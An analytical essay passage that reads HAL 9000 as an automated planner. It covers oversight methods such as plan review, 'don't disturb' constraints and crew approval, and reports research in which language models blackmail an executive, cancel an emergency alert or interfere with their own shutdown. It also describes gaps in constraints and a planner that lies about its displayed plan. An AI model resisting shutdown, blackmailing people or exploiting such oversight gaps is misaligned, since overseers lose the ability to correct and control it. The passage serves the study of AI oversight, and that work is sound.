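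Stephen Smith, Dana Nau and Thomas Throop dealt with this in the mid-1990s in a program called Tignum 2. It used a form of hierarchical planning that considered recognised tactics instead of every legal card, which made the search small enough to finish during a game. One of these tactics is the finesse, which gains a trick if a particular opponent holds a missing high card. The program also worked out how the opponents might respond at each point. The commercial program Bridge Baron used the method and won the world computer bridge championship in 1997, the year Wilkins's chapter came out.

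The bridge program Tignum 2 shows that planners of the period could handle opponents and hidden information when people had supplied the tactics. But the rules of bridge limit what an opponent can do, and every card played is one of a known 52. No such rules limit Bowman, who gets back into the ship by using his pod's explosive bolts for something they were not meant for.

### Why HAL does it

The table does not specify when the plot begins, because "Poole outside the ship" could be either a goal or a precondition. SIPE would use any means it had to achieve a goal, but it never tried to make a precondition true. If a precondition was false, SIPE rejected the operator as unsuitable. So if Poole's being outside is a precondition, HAL waits for him to go out and then takes the opportunity. If it is a goal, HAL needs a way to send him out, such as a false report about the antenna.

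The second version is the theory that HAL planned everything from the start. The timing somewhat supports it, since HAL is telling Bowman its suspicions that the mission is odd when it breaks off to announce the fault. HAL later advises putting the unit back, which also sends a man outside again, and accepts a short loss of contact with Earth.

However, a fake fault in the AE-35 would be a strange choice for a careful plotter. The crew can test the unit, and Mission Control has a twin computer that can check the prediction. Reporting the fault first makes the men suspicious of HAL, which creates the threat that HAL then has to remove. HAL also lets Bowman come back safely from the first trip to the antenna.

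An honest mistake followed by self-protection fits the film better. HAL advises letting the unit fail, as one would expect of a machine that believes its own prediction. HAL also slips earlier, in the chess game, when it announces "Queen to Bishop three" instead of "six". Campbell cites an article in which the grandmaster Larry Evans pointed this out, but allows that it may have been the writers' oversight. Dennett thinks mistakes are unavoidable in a machine like HAL. Its name stands for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer", and heuristic programs save time by taking risky shortcuts, so they must sometimes be wrong. He regards the claim that HAL is incapable of error as the weakest point in Clarke's story.

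In Clarke's novels, HAL makes the mistake because it has to report information truthfully but also has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. Dennett quotes a passage in which the conflict between truth and concealment is slowly destroying HAL's integrity, and HAL begins to make mistakes it cannot see. In the sequel, *2010*, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, gives much the same diagnosis.

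As a planning problem, this involves two conditions that cannot both hold while the two men are awake and asking questions. A planner could satisfy both by killing the men, since HAL would then have nobody to lie to. On this account, HAL has a reason to kill before anyone mentions disconnection. The account explains the sleepers' deaths in the novel less well, because they had been told the mission's purpose before they went into hibernation. Those deaths make more sense as a response to the threat of disconnection, which is also in the novel.

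The novels' conflict and the honest mistake are compatible, and together they probably explain HAL best. In this account, the secrecy causes the error, the error leads to talk of disconnection, and HAL kills to avoid being disconnected. The claim that the secrecy caused the error comes from the books and is never made in the film.

A 1997 spoof in *AI Magazine* blamed emotional stress instead. Dennett takes a version of this idea seriously. HAL might have states that work like emotions, directing its attention and setting its priorities, and these could break down as they do in people. He thinks such a breakdown would reduce HAL's responsibility for the killings.

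Any planner with "HAL is working" among its conditions would try to protect HAL, so fear isn't needed to explain why HAL protects itself. Emotion is more useful for explaining HAL's poor judgement, especially its decision to kill Poole instead of waiting to see whether the unit failed.

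## What machine planning implies for human oversight

Neither Stork's summary of Wilkins's chapter, which *HAL Origins* reproduces, nor the sentence about it in Kirkus Reviews mentions advice on how people should supervise a planner. Wilkins's other work deals with supervision, because people had to decide whether to act on SIPE-2's plans. Other researchers have tried other ways to control a planner, some of them with HAL explicitly in mind.

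### Reading the plan

SIPE-2 linked each goal in a plan to the steps that depended on it, so a user could pick a step and trace its purpose. If HAL worked this way, its plan would include the step "kill Poole", with links leading from it to the goal "HAL is working". Anyone who read the plan before Poole went outside would see that it included killing him.

Wilkins and desJardins argued in 2001 that people need to be able to guide a planner and judge its plans, because most real problems have no precise measure of success. The political consequences of a military action may decide whether it is worth taking, but nobody can quantify them. It is also hard to specify in advance when a situation justifies breaking a rule. The military planner that Wilkins and Desimone described had a colour map display. Users of the oil-spill system could see on a map where the equipment would go, and could give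 up on one stretch of shore if they thought its equipment would do more good elsewhere.

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program build and revise a plan together. A SIPE user could watch the plan develop and step in to guide it, or let the program continue alone. Williams (2012), in *Autonomy Practices*, gives the example of MAPGEN, which NASA staff on Earth used to plan the daily activities of the two rovers that landed on Mars in 2004.

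However, a reviewer can judge only the plan on display. Even an honest plan can be too long to check properly, as SIPE-2's plan for the office building may well have been. A dishonest planner is a worse problem. HAL's advice to put the AE-35 unit back requires a man to go outside, but so does a plan to kill him there, and a reviewer couldn't tell the two plans apart from that step. SIPE-2 couldn't have misled anyone this way, because it displayed the plan it was working on. HAL can lie, so reading its displayed plan would help the crew only if they could be sure HAL was using that plan.

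Reviewers also have to check the plans a machine gives them. In his chess chapter, Murray Campbell notes that Poole resigns almost immediately when HAL announces mate, without checking the moves, so he misses HAL's mistake.

### Forbidding some effects

A planner can do some of the checking itself if people tell it which effects to avoid. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington proposed this in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In the paper's example, a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. This achieves the goal it was given, which did not include preserving the files.

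Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint to a planner. "Don't disturb C" means that if C is true of something at the start, it must still be true of that thing after every action in the plan. "Restore C" is weaker because it allows C to become false along the way, as long as it is true again at the end. A program with a "restore" constraint on a locked door can unlock the door if it locks it again before the plan ends. Neither constraint requires the program to fix anything that was already wrong at the start.

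If HAL had to plan under the constraint "don't disturb that a person is alive", it could not plan to kill Poole or cut off the sleepers' life support, because the operators for these actions list deaths among their effects. A "restore" constraint on the life support would be much less useful, because HAL could satisfy it by switching the equipment off, waiting until the sleepers died, and switching it back on.

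HAL could still lock Bowman out. In the table of HAL's operators, this action's only effect is that Bowman can't use the pod bay, so a planner checking for deaths would find none. A programmer could add a rule that someone stuck in a pod dies when the air runs out, and the planner could then deduce the death. The main objection to Weld and Etzioni's constraints is that people have to describe a harm before a planner can avoid it. The constraints also apply only to changes that the planner's own actions make. If the sleepers' life support failed by itself, HAL could leave it broken, so the constraints don't cover the part of Asimov's rule about inaction.

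Protecting the crew's ability to disconnect HAL might be easier than defining harm, because disconnection has only two preconditions in the table. If both had "don't disturb" constraints, HAL could not lock the memory room or kill the last person awake on the ship, but it could still try to talk the crew out of disconnecting it.

Even this leaves a gap, because once Poole and Bowman are both outside, nobody awake is aboard and one of the preconditions is already false. If HAL starts a new plan at that moment, keeping the doors shut doesn't disturb any precondition that still holds. The programmer would also have to protect the crew's way back in.

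### Limiting what the planner can do alone

In May 1999, NASA let a planning program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, an experimental space probe. The program received goals from the ground and worked out the commands itself. Edward Willett's column *Happy birthday, HAL* quotes Douglas Bernard, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as hoping that "someday we make HAL 9000". Another scientist said "We can perform a lobotomy" if the program went wrong.

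The first test began on 17 May. According to Williams, the Remote Agent planned a course correction, diagnosed a camera as stuck in the "on" position, and made a new plan because the camera was using too much power. In the second test, on 21 May, it reset a faulty device, determined that a sensor's failure was harmless and carried on, and switched to another way of thrusting when a thruster stuck closed. The engineers had simulated these failures.

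The Remote Agent also had a real failure. On 18 May it did not turn off the ion engine when it should have. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that ground staff noticed the problem, collected what information they could and stopped the program. The cause was a deadlock, in which two parts of the software each waited for the other, and it could happen only with unlucky timing. The team decided that a repeat was unlikely and that changing the software in flight was not worth the risk. They ran the second test without fixing the fault, and it met the remaining objectives.

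*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) reports that in 1997 researchers had already used an automatic checking tool to find the same kind of error in another part of the program. Even a correct plan can fail if the software that carries it out gets stuck. But people on the ground could stop the Remote Agent without its cooperation, whereas Bowman has to get past doors that HAL controls.

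A signal takes 35 to 52 minutes to travel between Earth and Jupiter, so staff on Earth can't intervene quickly there. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center designed a planning system for missions with such delays and named it after HAL. *The HAL 9000 Planning Engine Design and Operational Requirements* (Shaughnessy, Stetson and Watson, 2012) presents the system in slides, and *The HAL 9000 Space Operating System Real-Time Planning Engine Design and Operations* (Stetson, Watson and Shaughnessy) explains how it would approve a plan.

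The design has nine planning programs, including separate ones for power, life support and communications. To change the plan, a program sends the new version to the others. Each accepts it or returns a reason for rejecting it, for example that two activities need the same equipment. The first program then revises its plan and tries again. If the programs haven't reached agreement after a set number of rounds (a diagram shows five), the system calls in the crew, who can edit the plan or approve it anyway. Before an approved plan takes effect, a safety program checks it against written rules. In "full auto mode" the system then carries out the plan's commands itself. The system also adjusts the plan to small things people do. For example, if somebody switches on a toaster, it adds the toaster to the plan.

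Dividing the work among programs is an improvement on HAL, because the program that handles communications can't cut off life support. However, the crew mostly hears about plans that the programs disagree on. If all nine programs accept a bad plan and it breaks none of the written rules, nobody has to ask the crew. The safety program has the same weakness as Weld and Etzioni's constraints, since it can only enforce rules that somebody wrote down.

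Pete Bonasso and colleagues at TRACLabs, a company in Texas, later built CASE ("cognitive architecture for space agents") to run a base on another planet. CASE has to share its plans with people and get their consent every time before carrying them out. *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive* (Choi, 2018) describes its three layers. One controls the hardware, one carries out routine procedures such as charging a rover, and one plans the day and reschedules activities after a problem such as a gas leak or a dust storm. CASE ran a simulated base for about four hours, and the researchers said it needed more work before it could run a real one.

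Programmers wrote SIPE-2's brewery operators, but they didn't write the schedules it made from them and couldn't have known every combination in advance. For this reason, it is only limited reassurance that, as Bonasso said of CASE, "it can't do anything it's not programmed to do", which was why his colleagues weren't worried about losing control of it. The consent rule is a better safeguard. However, after several months a crew might approve plans as quickly as Poole resigns his chess game to HAL, and four hours of simulation can't show whether they would still read them carefully.

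A person's approval of a plan raises the question of who is responsible if someone dies. In his chapter of the book, *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, Dennett argues that a machine can be morally responsible only if it has beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. The chess computer Deep Blue shows little sign of these, but HAL seems to have them, for example when it says it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. HAL could therefore be to blame, though Dennett thinks it might plead duress, since it was defending itself and perhaps the mission. He adds that its trainers may be at fault if they never explained that disconnection is reversible. SIPE-2 would fail his test, so responsibility would fall on the people who wrote its operators and approved its plans.

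### Language models that face shutdown

Researchers have put language models in situations much like HAL's. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models handle email at a fictional company. In one test, the model had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive with different aims was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him over the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

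As with HAL, the shutdown threatened the goal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goal. A planner that pursued only the goal would have had no reason to resist replacement. In another test, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert, which closely resembles HAL's treatment of the sleepers.

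These scenarios are very artificial, as the researchers acknowledged. The emails left the model few other options and put the important facts close together, so blackmail may have looked like the expected next move. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. This criticism has some force against claims about what the models want, but less against the blackmail rates, which come from repeated runs with comparison conditions.

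Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) ran a simpler experiment, without the office scenario, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models easy problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, up to 97% of the time. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined an earlier version of this experiment and found that the models they tested complied once the instructions made it clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Much of the resistance therefore probably arose because the instructions didn't make clear which took priority. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of it, since Schlatter and colleagues still saw some models interfere after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

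Newer models have done better. Anthropic reported very little behaviour of this kind in *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025). But the model often wrote that it might be in a test, and it behaved worse in some cases when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The improvement is therefore hard to measure with tests that a model can recognise.

With SIPE-2, a researcher could have settled such questions by looking at the goals and operators. A language model doesn't store either in a readable form. What it has learned is spread over billions of numbers, and the nearest thing to a plan is often the reasoning it writes before acting. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how far people can trust this reasoning. They added hints to questions and picked out the cases where a model had used the hint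 to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

The written reasoning is still worth reading, because models in the blackmail tests often stated their intentions openly. But a reader can't assume it is complete, and a "don't disturb" constraint is hard to apply without a list of effects to check it against. Limiting authority depends less on understanding the model. A person who had to approve each outgoing email could have stopped the blackmail without knowing why the model attempted it.

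AI companies have also written rules about shutdown. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to adopt goals of their own such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic allows Claude to disagree with a decision to shut it down but not to undermine it. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) requires models to accept shutdown and ranks human control above finishing a task, the reverse of HAL's apparent priorities. Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the draft at the time of publication. A planner with a "don't disturb" constraint rejects every plan it can see would violate that constraint. A language model has to learn such a rule from training and apply it in situations the training may not have covered.
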